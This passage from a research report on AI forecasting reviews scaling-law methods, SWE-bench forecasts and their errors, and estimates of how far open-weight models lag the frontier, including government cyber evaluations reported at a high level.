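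In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) avoided this problem by using test scores to measure ability. Their method has four steps.

1. Collect the scores of many models on ordinary benchmarks. Ruan and colleagues used 77 models from 21 families, with tests of general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming, among others.
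2. Reduce the scores to a few numbers per model with principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combinations of scores on which the models differ most. The leading component was roughly a weighted average of all the scores and accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. Three components together accounted for about 97%.
3. Fit a sigmoid that relates these ability numbers to scores on the benchmark of interest.
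4. For a new model, compute its ability numbers and read its expected score off the curve.

In symbols, the expected accuracy of model m on the target benchmark is

accuracy ≈ σ(β · S_m + α), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

S_m contains the model's three ability numbers, and the weights β and the constant α are estimated in the fit. A separate equation, S_m ≈ θ_f · log C_m + ν_f, relates these abilities to the model's training compute, C_m. The constants θ_f and ν_f differ between model families. Families therefore differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability, but a given level of ability leads to the same score on the target benchmark in every family.

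To test this, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves on 47 weaker models and predicted the scores of 30 stronger ones. They included four tasks that other researchers had called emergent, meaning that small models do no better than chance and larger ones suddenly succeed. With so many models on one scale, the jumps were steep but smooth curves. The researchers could often use models that scored only slightly above chance to predict where the rise would occur. They also predicted GPT-4's performance accurately from much weaker models on two collections of agent tasks, and programming scores contributed heavily to those predictions.

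Researchers who already know the results can unintentionally choose a method that predicts them correctly. Ruan and colleagues therefore published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them against 20 models released later, up to 1 September 2024, including the largest Llama 3.1. The curves for the emergent tasks still predicted the new models' performance accurately. This is better evidence than a backtest, but the check ended just before what would have been the hardest case for the method, the preview of OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, released on 12 September 2024.

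The method predicts one set of scores from another, or from training compute within a known model family. A model that doesn't exist yet has no scores, and developers of frontier models seldom disclose their training compute. To forecast next year's scores, a forecaster also has to predict where the new models will fall on the ability scale.

### Matching a task's demands to a model's abilities

Both methods predict averages, which are of little help with individual tasks. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks and models on the same scales, so evaluators can compare what a task demands with what a model can do.

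The researchers' test collection, ADeLe, has 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and each question has a demand level from 0 to 5 or above on each of 18 scales. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding what other people think, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the question is and how much work it takes, since a question made up of ten easy sums can still be hard. A question from a classic psychological test, about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has moved without her knowledge, might have level 4 for understanding what other people think and level 0 for arithmetic. GPT-4o assigned the levels using written rubrics, and the researchers compared a sample of its ratings with human ratings.

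A language model that answers the whole collection gets an ability score on each scale, which is roughly the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because the task requires level 4 on the second scale and the model has only 2. This comparison also shows which ability the model would have to improve. For their actual predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a small statistical model for each of 15 language models to estimate, from a question's demand levels, how likely the language model was to answer it correctly.

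The measure of accuracy was AUROC, the probability that the predictor gave the model a better chance on a randomly chosen question it solved than on a randomly chosen question it failed. Guessing gives 0.5, and so does predicting the model's average score for every question. Predictions from the demand levels scored 0.84 on questions like those used for training, 0.81 on types of task held back from training, and 0.75 on entire benchmarks held back. A language model fine-tuned to predict success from the text of the question did equally well on questions like those used for training, but scored only 0.69 on the held-back benchmarks.

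Reasoning models were harder to predict on new benchmarks. The prediction score for o1 fell from 0.85 on familiar material to 0.71, while GPT-4o's fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the collection had too few questions hard enough to make the best models fail. If so, it will need harder questions for each new generation of models.

All of these predictions are for models that had already answered the questions. ADeLe can help an evaluator judge whether a tested model will manage an untested task, but it provides no such evidence about untested models. An evaluator could extend the trend in each of the 18 abilities and compare the projected profile with a task's demands. This might show which ability is limiting models, which a single overall trend can't show, but Zhou and colleagues didn't test this method. They also note that the collection has few tasks for agents,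 so it covers little of what matters in hacking or automated research.

### A forecast with a known outcome

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, February 2025) combined a trend over dates with a common ability scale to make predictions for the start of 2026. Its main target was SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model receives a problem description and has to change the code so that a set of tests passes.

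Pimpale and colleagues measured each model's ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. The site turned these choices into Elo ratings, as used in chess. To make the forecast, the researchers fitted a straight line to the ratings of record-setting models over time, and then a sigmoid that relates a model's rating to its benchmark score.

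Suppose, using invented numbers, that the best model has a rating of 1,300 and scores 40%. The best rating rises by 10 points a month, and each 100 points multiply the odds of success by about 3.3 (adding 1.2 on the logarithmic scale that a sigmoid uses). After a year the best rating is 1,420 and the expected score is 74%. After another year they are 1,540 and 92%. The rating rises by 120 points each year, but the expected score rises by 34 percentage points in the first year and 18 in the second.

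Pimpale and colleagues chose this method after backtesting six methods on 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups. For each group after the first, they fitted every method to all earlier groups and predicted the results. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) for record-setting models, in percentage points.

| Ability scale between input and benchmark | Predicting from release date | Predicting from training compute |
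|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| Leading component of benchmark scores | 8.2 | 10.5 |

The leading component, taken from Ruan and colleagues, did slightly better than the rating. Pimpale and colleagues used the rating anyway because nearly every frontier model had one, and they used dates because developers no longer disclosed training compute. Some of the backtests looked only two months ahead, so they were weak evidence of how well the method would forecast over most of a year.

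The paper made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. The low forecast used results from 17 models run in one simple scaffold with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, with each run limited to 50 messages and 2 million tokens. The high forecast added the best scores on public leaderboards, where teams had built elaborate scaffolds for this benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in the simple scaffold but 62.2% in the best public one.

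By early 2026, both forecasts could be compared with actual results. The maintainers of SWE-bench run a comparison called Bash Only, which tests every model in the same minimal scaffold, with a command line and no special tools. Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, reported that Claude Opus 4.5 came first in the February 2026 run with 76.8%, followed by Gemini 3 Flash with 75.8%. Claude Opus 4.5 had been out since November, so its score is a fair comparison for January. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, published the same month as the run, gives 80.9% as the best score reported with any scaffold.

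| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, early 2025 | Forecast for January 2026 | Best result by February 2026 | Error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple scaffold | 33% | 54% | 76.8% | 23 points too low |
| Best reported | 62.2% | 87% | 80.9% | 6 points too high |
| Difference | 29 points | 33 points | 4 points | |

The low-elicitation forecast was off by more than twice the typical error in the backtests, and the high-elicitation forecast was off by less than the typical error. Both used the same line for ratings over time, and an error in that line would have pushed both forecasts in the same direction. They erred in opposite directions, so at least part of the error must come from the curves that convert ratings to scores, and above all from the assumption that a simple scaffold would continue to lower a model's score by about 30 points.

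The simple scaffold's disadvantage nearly vanished within a year. The most likely reason is that developers trained models to do things the elaborate scaffolds had handled, such as planning a repair, checking it and trying again. The two leading models in the Bash Only comparison ran with a high reasoning setting, so they used a lot of extra computation within a single attempt. Pimpale and colleagues had fitted nearly all their curves to models that predated this change. They warned that reasoning models might invalidate the predictions and make progress faster than forecast, and progress with the simple scaffold was faster.

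They also predicted when scores would reach 90%. The central estimate for high elicitation was March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. For low elicitation, it was January 2028. On 1 September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.00% in mini-SWE-agent, the scaffold that the Bash Only comparison uses. Models in a simple scaffold thus passed 90% at least 16 months before the low-elicitation estimate and within the high-elicitation interval.

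### A damaged criterion

OpenAI had stopped using the benchmark by the time it published its February 2026 article. The best score had risen by only 6 points in six months, so its researchers audited the 27.6% of problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training.

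Multiplying the two percentages gives at least 16.4% of the whole benchmark, or about 82 of the 500 problems. If no model could pass those tests, the highest possible score would be below 84%. Pimpale and colleagues had assumed a ceiling of 100%, so their forecast of 87% may have been too high because of the tests, rather than because models improved more slowly than expected.

The later scores make this harder to interpret. A model that solves 97% of 500 problems fails only 15, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed ones. The tests may reject some correct solutions but accept others, and stronger models may more often produce one that passes. Or the models may be reproducing the original repairs from their training data. The score alone doesn't show which explanation is right, and the two have very different implications for how well such a model would repair new software.

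The flaws don't fully explain the low-elicitation forecast's 23-point error. Tests that reject correct solutions lower scores, so without them the forecast would have been even further below the actual result. Contamination raises scores and could account for part of the error, but OpenAI's findings don't show how much.

Smaller differences between test set-ups can also move a score by a few points. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that its version of the benchmark leaves out 16 of the 500 problems because they don't run reliably on Epoch AI's computers. OpenAI used 477 problems to test GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 to test Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits, and scores rose significantly. A forecast of a "SWE-bench Verified" score that doesn't name the version can therefore be right on one leaderboard and wrong on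 another.

Maintainers may also reject code that passes the benchmark's tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's software projects reviewed solutions by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, alongside the original human repairs. They would have turned down many solutions that had passed. The three projects supply only 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. Even an accurate forecast of test scores could overestimate how much work these models save a maintainer.

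### Predicting newer models from how they solve easy problems

Once several models score above 95% on a benchmark, their scores reveal little about which is best, and later models have little room to score higher. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) examined whether evaluators can still learn something from how a model solves problems that have become easy.

The researchers, from LASR Labs, AISI and other institutions, reconstructed the situation from past releases. They divided models into half-year groups and used each group to calibrate predictions for the next. A problem counted as easy if the three best models of the earlier half-year all solved it. The prediction method estimated a newer model's ability on the remaining, harder problems using only transcripts (full records of the model's work) of easy problems the model had solved correctly. The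 researchers measured that ability with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together.

One study tested four prediction methods in science, mathematics, programming and computer security. The best method used a language model to compare the transcripts of two models at a time and judge which showed more ability. For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, its mean squared error was 0.26. A simple baseline, which assumed that each new model was as good as the average model of the previous half-year, had an error of 1.37, about five times as much. The language-model method did best in programming, where its error was 0.14 against the baseline's 2.14, and in computer security, where it was 0.26 against 1.39. In science and mathematics, its advantage was too small to rule out chance.

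These predictions can only be made once the new model is available, because the judge needs its transcripts. The method could help evaluators assess a new model quickly before they have built a harder test, but a government couldn't use it to predict what next year's models will do. The study is still relevant to forecasting because it tests whether a relationship learned from one generation of models holds for the next.

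The judge's errors didn't grow for models that far outperformed the best of the previous six months, but the other three methods' errors did. The judge also made six closed models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, easier to place, even though their reasoning was hidden.

The relationship failed when developers began to train models differently. In mathematics, the researchers calibrated the judge on models from late 2024, then applied it to eight models from early 2025. The mean squared error was 0.24 for the three non-reasoning models and 6.20 for the five reasoning models. The judge underestimated all five reasoning models, by 2.1 to 3.0 units. In the simplest version of item response theory, a model underestimated by that much would solve a problem 89% to 95% of the time when it was expected to solve it half the time.

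Reasoning models write far more before they answer, which might have confused the judge. When the researchers removed the reasoning from the transcripts, the error fell to 3.37, still about 14 times the error for the other models. With only five models, that reduction could be due to chance. Only science and mathematics had data going back to early 2024, and the judge did no better than the simple average in four of their ten half-year tests. One of the four was mathematics in early 2026, long after reasoning models had become normal, so the arrival of a new training method can't explain every failure.

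### Two arguments against forecasting from evaluations

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can't reliably forecast the specific capabilities of future models. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. They consider evaluations useful for establishing the minimum a model can do, but they reject a common method of forecasting from them. In this method, developers test for precursor capabilities, which are milder abilities that should appear before a dangerous one. If a model lacks the precursors, the developer assumes it can safely train a somewhat larger model before testing again.

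Forecasting a dangerous ability from its precursors requires that precursors exist, that testers can measure them, and that enough time passes before the dangerous ability appears. Barnett and Thiergart see no good reason to rely on any of these conditions. The time between the precursor and the dangerous ability may be shorter than the interval between tests, or one underlying improvement may produce both at once, leaving no warning period. Breakthroughs, including better elicitation, can also cause sudden jumps in capability. In one of their examples, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws in an early evaluation and 71% on the first attempt after another team built a better scaffold.

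Erdil (2025), then a researcher at Epoch AI, makes a broader objection in *What AI can currently do is not the story*. He accepts that extending trends is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level. But he argues that it fails for tasks AI can't do at all, and that those tasks will account for most of AI's later economic effect. As evidence, he cites past forecasts. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Frey and Osborne expected computers to be useful mainly where programmers could write down explicit rules. Later in the decade, when most successful systems classified data or predicted values, economists described AI as a technology for cheap prediction. Andrew Ng's 2016 table of important AI abilities contains no programming, mathematics, question answering or image generation.

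Erdil would instead estimate how hard a task is from what the human brain needs to perform it. By his figures, a brain does about 10^15 operations per second, or about 10^24 by the age of 30. AI developers already have that much computing, so they must lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution's search for one took at most 10^45 operations. Erdil assumes that the computing needed to find another is equally likely to fall at any order of magnitude between what developers have already used and this limit. If developers increase their cumulative computing 1,000-fold by 2030, they will cover 3 of the 15 or more remaining orders of magnitude. That gives them about a 20% chance of finding such an algorithm by then, which he halves to allow for errors in the reasoning.

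The result depends heavily on the assumption about orders of magnitude, for which there is little evidence either way. The method also can't predict when a model will pass a particular test. It may be a useful warning against assuming that AI in 2035 will resemble AI today, but a regulator deciding whether to retest a model in six months needs something more specific.

For scores on a fixed set of tasks over a few months, Barnett and Thiergart's conclusion is too pessimistic. Ruan and colleagues published their curves in advance, and models released over the following months fit them. The high-elicitation forecast for SWE-bench Verified was off by 6 points after nearly a year, and the benchmark had faulty tests. Ruan and colleagues also predicted agent performance from simpler tests, which suggests that some abilities have measurable precursors. But none of these studies examined a dangerous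 capability and its supposed precursor, so the claim that matters most to Barnett and Thiergart remains largely untested.

Their point about sudden jumps holds up much better. Reasoning training broke the relationship between transcripts and mathematical ability in early 2025, and it probably explains much of why simple scaffolds scored 23 points above their forecast. In both cases forecasters underestimated the models, as AISI did with its 8-month doubling time.

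The same results raise doubts about Erdil's distinction between tasks AI can partly do and tasks it can't do at all. Models in a simple scaffold could already solve a third of the SWE-bench problems when Pimpale and colleagues made their forecast, so Erdil would expect extrapolation to work fairly well. It didn't, because developers changed how they trained models. Ruan and colleagues, by contrast, predicted sharp rises in performance from models that were barely better than chance. Over a year or so, whether AI can already do a task may therefore matter less than whether developers keep training models in the same way. Forecasts this short make it hard to test Erdil's argument about the next decade, but developers are very likely to make at least one such change in that time.

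A forecaster can allow for this by assigning a separate probability to a change of training method, which mostly means giving more weight to early dates. In Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts, the uncertainty instead extended further towards late dates for all three benchmarks. They expected models to match human experts on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, around December 2026, with a 95% interval that ran from 16 months before that date to more than six years after it.

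## How long frontier capabilities take to become widely available

To predict when other people will have a capability that a restricted frontier model is known to have, forecasters need the availability lag for each access tier. Researchers have mostly measured this lag for open-weight models, because outsiders can test them and their release dates are on record. Recent estimates range from about three to ten months. Some of that spread reflects real differences between tasks, but much of it comes from how researchers define and measure the lag.

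### Looking back and looking ahead

Take an open-weight model that comes out on date t and scores s on a test. Its lag is the time since a closed model first scored that high:

backward lag = t − (first date on which a closed model scored at least s).

Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 20 April 2026 and scores 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines benchmarks into a single scale, on which GPT-5 scores 150. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scores 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. Epoch AI finds that the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

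After a worrying test result, a government would rather know how long open-weight models will take to match today's best closed model:

forward lag = (first date on which an open-weight model scores at least S) − T,

where S is the best closed score on date T. Since the match lies in the future, forecasters usually borrow the backward lag instead. The two are equal as long as open and closed models improve at the same steady pace, but not when the pace changes. In an example with invented numbers, closed models gain 10 points a year until 1 January 2026 and 20 points a year afterwards. On that day closed models stand at 60 points and open-weight models at 50.

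| | Open-weight models also double their pace | Open-weight models keep their old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Backward lag on 1 January 2026 | 12 months | 12 months |
| Forward lag on 1 January 2026 | 6 months | 12 months |
| Backward lag on 1 January 2027 | 6 months | 12 months |
| Forward lag on 1 January 2027 | 6 months | 24 months |

If open-weight models speed up too, a forecaster who relies on the backward lag in January 2026 will predict that they reach 60 points six months later than they actually do. If they don't speed up, the backward lag is 12 months in both January 2026 and January 2027, even though they will need two years from the second date to match the closed models of that time. The gap in points gives an earlier warning because it grows from 10 to 20 during that year.

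The average lag should also include levels that open-weight models haven't reached yet. Suppose closed models passed four levels 24, 18, 12 and 6 months ago. Open-weight models matched the oldest level after 6 months and the next after 8, but haven't matched the other two. The average of the two finished waits is 7 months. The unfinished waits have already lasted 12 and 6 months, so the average of all four will be at least 8 months, and that minimum will rise until open-weight models match both remaining levels. Medical researchers treat survival data the same way, counting patients who are still alive when a study ends as having survived at least until then.

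### The lag on Epoch AI's index

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged behind the frontier by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. Individual lags varied far more. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4's release, while Llama 3.1-405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, after only a month. Llama stayed level with the best closed models until OpenAI released o1-mini, one of its first reasoning models, in September 2024.

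Epoch AI estimated the average lag by comparing the dates on which closed and open-weight models reached the same score, so it could include only scores that open-weight models have already reached. Leaving out the scores they have not yet reached makes the average lag look shorter than it is. However, several new open-weight models had too few benchmark results to get an index score, which made the most recent gap look larger.

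Epoch AI used a different method and reported a lag of four months for January to May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and counted back to the last date on which the frontier wasn't clearly ahead of that model. The lag grows by a day for every day without a better open-weight release, so a model that is four months behind at release is six months behind two months later. The two figures are weak evidence that the lag has grown, because the methods differ and four months lies well inside the earlier interval.

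The four-month lag also depends on what counts as catching up. Index scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If Epoch AI had required the open-weight model's central estimate to be higher, the lag would have been six months. A rough calculation from the gap in scores gives a similar lag. The gap averaged 8 points over the same months, and the frontier, rising 14 points a year, takes about seven months to gain that much. Four months is therefore closer to the shortest lag the data allow than to the most likely one.

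### Home computers, free services and other tests

Most leading open-weight models are too large for a home computer. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated how far behind the frontier a person would be if they ran models on a single top gaming graphics card, which then cost less than $2,500.

The model has to fit in the graphics card's memory, which is about 29.8 GiB on Nvidia's RTX 5090. A working text of 8,000 tokens takes up about 6.6 GiB and supporting software another 2. The remaining 21.2 GiB can hold roughly 40 billion parameters at 0.54 bytes each, a typical figure for compressed models. Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the best scores of models below this size limit and another to the best scores of all models. The first line trailed the second by 6.3 months on a composite index, 7.3 and 7.4 months on two tests of academic knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 months on Chatbot Arena's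 user ratings.

Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to optimise small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. The Arena result fits that warning. Long reasoning also takes up memory, about 15 GiB for 20,000 tokens, which leaves room for only about 25 billion parameters. The best model that fits on the card for such tasks is therefore smaller than the estimate assumes, and probably further behind.

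Free chat services reach many more people, but there are few estimates of their lag. The blog solresol points out that these services often run on smaller models, and its author guesses that they are six to nine months behind. Scores on the index roughly support this guess. GPT-5.4 mini, released in March 2026, scores 148.7, and GPT-5, released seven months earlier, scores 150. The blog also mentions a comparison that implies a shorter lag, in which GPT-5.4 mini is about on par with the three-month-old GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.2 scores 5 points higher on the index.

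The lag on a single skill can differ from the overall lag. *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of findings, includes a test in which models answer questions about 60 photographs of furniture assembly. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models were about seven months behind.

The table compares these estimates with two from government institutes. One is from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. The other is from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which compared American and Chinese models rather than closed and open-weight ones. Its result is still relevant to open-weight models because the leading Chinese model it tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has open weights.

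| Source | Measure | Period or date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Epoch Capabilities Index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Epoch Capabilities Index | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 under the stricter rule) |
| Epoch AI | Four measures, models that fit on one gaming card | August 2025 | 6 to 12 months |
| Epoch AI | Photographs of furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
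| CAISI | 16 benchmarks in five fields | May 2026 | About 8 months |
| AISI | Hacking tasks and simulated networks | Models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Hacking tasks and simulated networks | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |

### AISI's study of hacking ability

AISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, and GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. Each was a candidate for the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out.

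One part of the study used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, breaking into a website or defeating weak encryption. Eighteen could be done by technical people with little security experience, eight usually required someone with more than ten years of it, and the other 44 were in between. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI also tested the models on its full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed models, so the tight token limit doesn't explain the result.

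The other part used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that the model must attack without human help. The range that AISI describes in detail, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 also kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to carry out such a long plan.

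DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on this range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier in hacking even when it was new. By the lag formula, DeepSeek V4 Pro was at least seven months behind, and probably more. AISI's overall figure of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI gives the ranges less weight than the short tasks because it has only a few ranges.

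AISI did no special elicitation for the open-weight models, and says it probably underestimated their best performance slightly because of this. The underestimate could be larger for a group that fine-tuned the model, which anyone with the weights can do. But the ranges have no active defenders or defensive tools, so a model that completes one might still fail against a well-protected company.

The narrower lag doesn't show that open-weight models will match the latest closed ones as quickly. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured. Open-weight models had not yet matched those jumps when AISI published its result, and AISI says the result doesn't predict whether they will.

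Later results in the same month showed another advance in open-weight models. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3. On the 32-step network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. It completed the whole attack in one run out of ten. This one release raised the best open-weight average by six steps, so a lag estimate based on two or three models can go out of date within weeks. Barry estimated the lag again in October, for GLM-5.3, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

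### Why the estimates disagree

Estimates of the lag behind the frontier vary even for a single model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. The developer's benchmark results put it about two months behind. AISI's short tasks put it five months behind, and the simulated network puts it at least seven months behind. CAISI estimates that it is about eight months behind, level with GPT-5.

CAISI's results suggest that much of the difference comes from which tests are used. On published science and mathematics tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6. It scored 90% against 91% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 97% against 92% on a mathematics competition. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on two tests whose questions aren't public. It scored 44% against 60% on PortBench, in which a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language, and 46% against 63% on ARC-AGI-2,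 a set of abstract puzzles.

Developers tuning models to public benchmarks, deliberately or by training on similar material, probably accounts for part of the eight months, and a real weakness at long tasks with tools for another part. Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private tests, which fits with tuning. But the published science and mathematics tests also leave stronger models little room to pull ahead, since even the much smaller GPT-5.4 mini scores 87% on GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek V4 Pro also trailed by 32% to 46% on hacking challenges that CAISI had taken from a university's online platform, and secrecy can't explain that result.

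In earlier years, too, the measured lag depended on the choice of tests. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, found that DeepSeek V3 was the first open-weight model to match GPT-4o on a composite of four benchmarks, in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o's release. On Epoch AI's index, Llama 3.1-405B had come within half a point of GPT-4o after two months.

Unequal scaffolds can distort the measured lag even when the tests are the same. If an evaluator runs a closed model in its developer's own programming agent and an open-weight model in a bare loop, the measured lag includes the effect of the different scaffolds, which can be as large as the lag itself. solresol quotes figures from an autumn 2025 tournament for AI forecasters run by Metaculus, a forecasting website. The five best scaffolded entries beat their unscaffolded baseline by 5 to 11 points per question, while new models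 were improving by about 0.9 points a month. Good scaffolding was therefore equivalent to roughly 6 to 12 months of progress. These figures cover only forecasting questions, and on SWE-bench Verified the advantage of elaborate scaffolds had nearly vanished for the leading models by early 2026. It may have lasted longer for open-weight models if their developers did less of the training that replaces a scaffold, but this is a guess.

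CAISI ran every model in the same simple scaffold with the same token budgets. This removes the unfair advantage of a better scaffold or a larger budget, though the shared scaffold may still suit some models better than others. Badly configured servers can also lower an open-weight model's score, so before evaluating DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented servers, CAISI reproduced the developer's own GPQA Diamond result to check its set-up.

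Nearly all of these estimates measure the lag from the date a closed model becomes public. Developers have their models before then, and sometimes withhold the most capable ones. If a company tests a model internally three months before release, an open-weight model that is four months behind the public frontier is seven months behind the company. A forecaster who starts from a test of an unreleased model should therefore add the time until its release to any published lag.

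### How followers catch up

Most developers of leading open-weight models have much less computing power than the frontier companies. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Yet Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5, scores within 2 points of it on the index. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took less than a tenth as much computing as training GPT-5, although its figure for GPT-5 is speculative.

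Followers need less computing power partly because they can copy methods. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several other developers had reasoning models within months of OpenAI's release of o1. Knowing that something works spares a follower many failed experiments, but the follower still has to train a new model, which might take three months.

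Distillation, in which the follower trains its own model on a frontier model's answers, can save more. Epoch AI guesses that this can cut the computing needed for broadly similar performance several-fold, though probably not tenfold. How well it works depends on the capability and on the size of the student. DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, into smaller models:

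| Model | MATH (mathematics) | AIME (competition mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| 32-billion-parameter student | 94.3% | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| 7-billion-parameter student | 92.8% | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| 1.5-billion-parameter student | 83.9% | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored nearly as high as R1 on MATH but about 22 to 24 points lower on the harder tests. Someone forecasting when a capability will reach home computers would want to know which of these tests the capability resembles.

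A follower can distil only from models it can use, so a company that restricts its best model to selected partners also slows distillation. The lag behind that model may then be longer than past averages suggest. Outsiders often can't tell how much a developer has relied on distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers. The White House claimed that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model, but Semafor's *View* notes that some experts are sceptical.

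Better algorithms help everyone who learns of them, so they widen access to a fixed level of ability without bringing followers closer to the frontier. Suppose reaching some level of ability takes 100 units of effective computing, which is hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. At an efficiency of 1, a leader with 100 units of hardware reaches that level and a follower with 10 units doesn't. If efficiency rises tenfold, the follower reaches it too, but the leader now has 1,000 effective units and has moved on to a higher level. Better algorithms may even leave followers further behind, because some of them, such as the Transformer design behind today's language models, save proportionally more at larger scale.

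Better algorithms alone can't explain the short lags. If efficiency tripled every year and nobody bought more hardware, the follower in the example would need about 25 months to reach the leader's old level. The measured lags are much shorter, so growing budgets, distillation and copied methods must account for much of the catching up.

Wider access matters most for harms that require a fixed level of skill. A model that can break into an old, unpatched router remains dangerous however far ahead the best models are. Progress at the frontier can also help defenders, because a company using the best closed model may find and fix flaws in its systems before attackers using an open-weight model can exploit them.

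Better hardware shortens the last step, in which frontier capabilities reach home computers. Nvidia's RTX 4090 can hold a compressed model of about 27 billion parameters, and its successor, the RTX 5090, can hold one of about 40 billion.

### The price of a token and the cost of a task

People can use a public model only if they can afford to run it. Epoch AI found that the price per token for a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, at different rates for different tasks. It argues that if this continues, any capability that exists today will soon be very cheap.

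However, the cost of a task may not fall as fast as the price of a token, because newer models often write more for each task. Epoch AI has also found that the average length of answers grows about 2.2-fold a year for ordinary models and 5-fold for reasoning models. A tenfold price fall over those 23 months is about 3.3-fold a year, so if the number of tokens needed for a task rose 5-fold a year, the task would become about 50% more expensive each year. The real effect is probably milder, because newer models also take on harder work and some prices fell much faster.

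CAISI compared the cost of using DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, a closed model of similar ability, on tasks that both had solved. DeepSeek V4 Pro's price was 23% lower per output token but more than twice as high per token of new input. Its cost per solved task ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher, depending on the benchmark.

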